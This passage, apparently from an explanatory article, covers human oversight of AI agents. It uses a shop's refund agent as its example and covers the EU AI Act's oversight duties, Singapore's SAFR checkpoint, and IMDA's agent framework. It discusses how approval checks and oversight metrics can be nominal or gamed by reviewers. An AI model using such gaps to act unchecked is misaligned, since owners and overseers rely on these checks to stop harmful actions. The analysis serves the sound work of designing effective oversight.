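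| A complaint about an action that raised no alert | A missing rule, or information the monitor couldn't see | Add the case to the replay collection and look for similar ones |
| One reviewer approves far more than the others | Different work, poor training or fatigue | Give both reviewers the same test cases before drawing conclusions |

The software can watch for most of these signs itself. AWS recommends monitoring the number of requests waiting for approval, to catch a backlog while it is still growing. A warning about the alert system should go to the provider or developer as well as the owner, since she may already be ignoring her messages.

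### What the rules require

Laws and official frameworks also call for human oversight, but they differ on whether the overseer must be competent. To work, a check has to change what the agent does when something is wrong, not just give someone the chance to object.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its oversight duties to "high-risk" systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. The duties probably wouldn't apply to the shop's refund agent, but they would normally apply to an agent that shortlisted applicants for a job at the shop.

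Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, including by understanding its limits, noticing anomalies, overriding its output and stopping it safely. The system must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the organisation that deploys the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system in use, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

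A reviewer who didn't understand the agent or had no power to stop it would not satisfy these duties, but neither article sets a minimum catch rate or requires planted tests. A company could appoint a trained person with full authority who then approved everything, and its paperwork would look complete. A regulator would still have grounds to object, because people must be able to oversee the system "effectively". A company whose own tests showed its reviewer stopping only 14% of breaches would have a hard time defending that arrangement.

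The duties don't apply yet because a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

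#### Singapore's framework for agents in finance

In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with banks and technology companies. SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that the checkpoint verifies the agent's identity, compares the action with the institution's rules, and returns one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, execute automatically or observe. A tamper-evident log records each decision.

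Fintech News Singapore reports that observed actions go ahead but are flagged for monitoring. This approach would suit a silent period. Institutions can build the checkpoint into an agent or put a gateway in front of an existing agent to intercept its calls.

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, so it is not binding. As the law firms describe it, SAFR provides a working check on the agent because every action must be assessed before it runs. The human check is only nominal, because a reviewer could approve every escalated action within a second and still leave a perfect log.

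The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) has also proposed guidelines that would set supervisory expectations for all financial institutions. The proposed controls include human oversight, testing and monitoring, which institutions would apply in proportion to the risk. Each institution would therefore decide how strong its human check should be.

#### Singapore's general framework for agents

IMDA's framework comes closest to describing a working check, although it too is voluntary. It recommends regular audits of human oversight, training in the ways agents commonly fail, and reviewers who know the subject. It also recommends denying an action by default when nobody can be reached or no approval policy covers it. Users may set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount, which is almost the same as the owner's $200 condition.

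Its two suggested indicators, the override rate and the response time, are still indirect. An organisation could improve both without preventing any more breaches, by asking reviewers to wait ten seconds and refuse one request in twenty. Planted tests are harder to pass that way if they include legitimate requests.

In The Business Times, Pan argues that a human checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if the person rarely intervenes, but that a bank should be able to explain which risk it controls. An owner may reasonably sign off on every refund so that someone is answerable for it. But until tests show that her sign-off stops bad refunds, she should assume it stops none and rely on the cap and the ceiling to protect her money.
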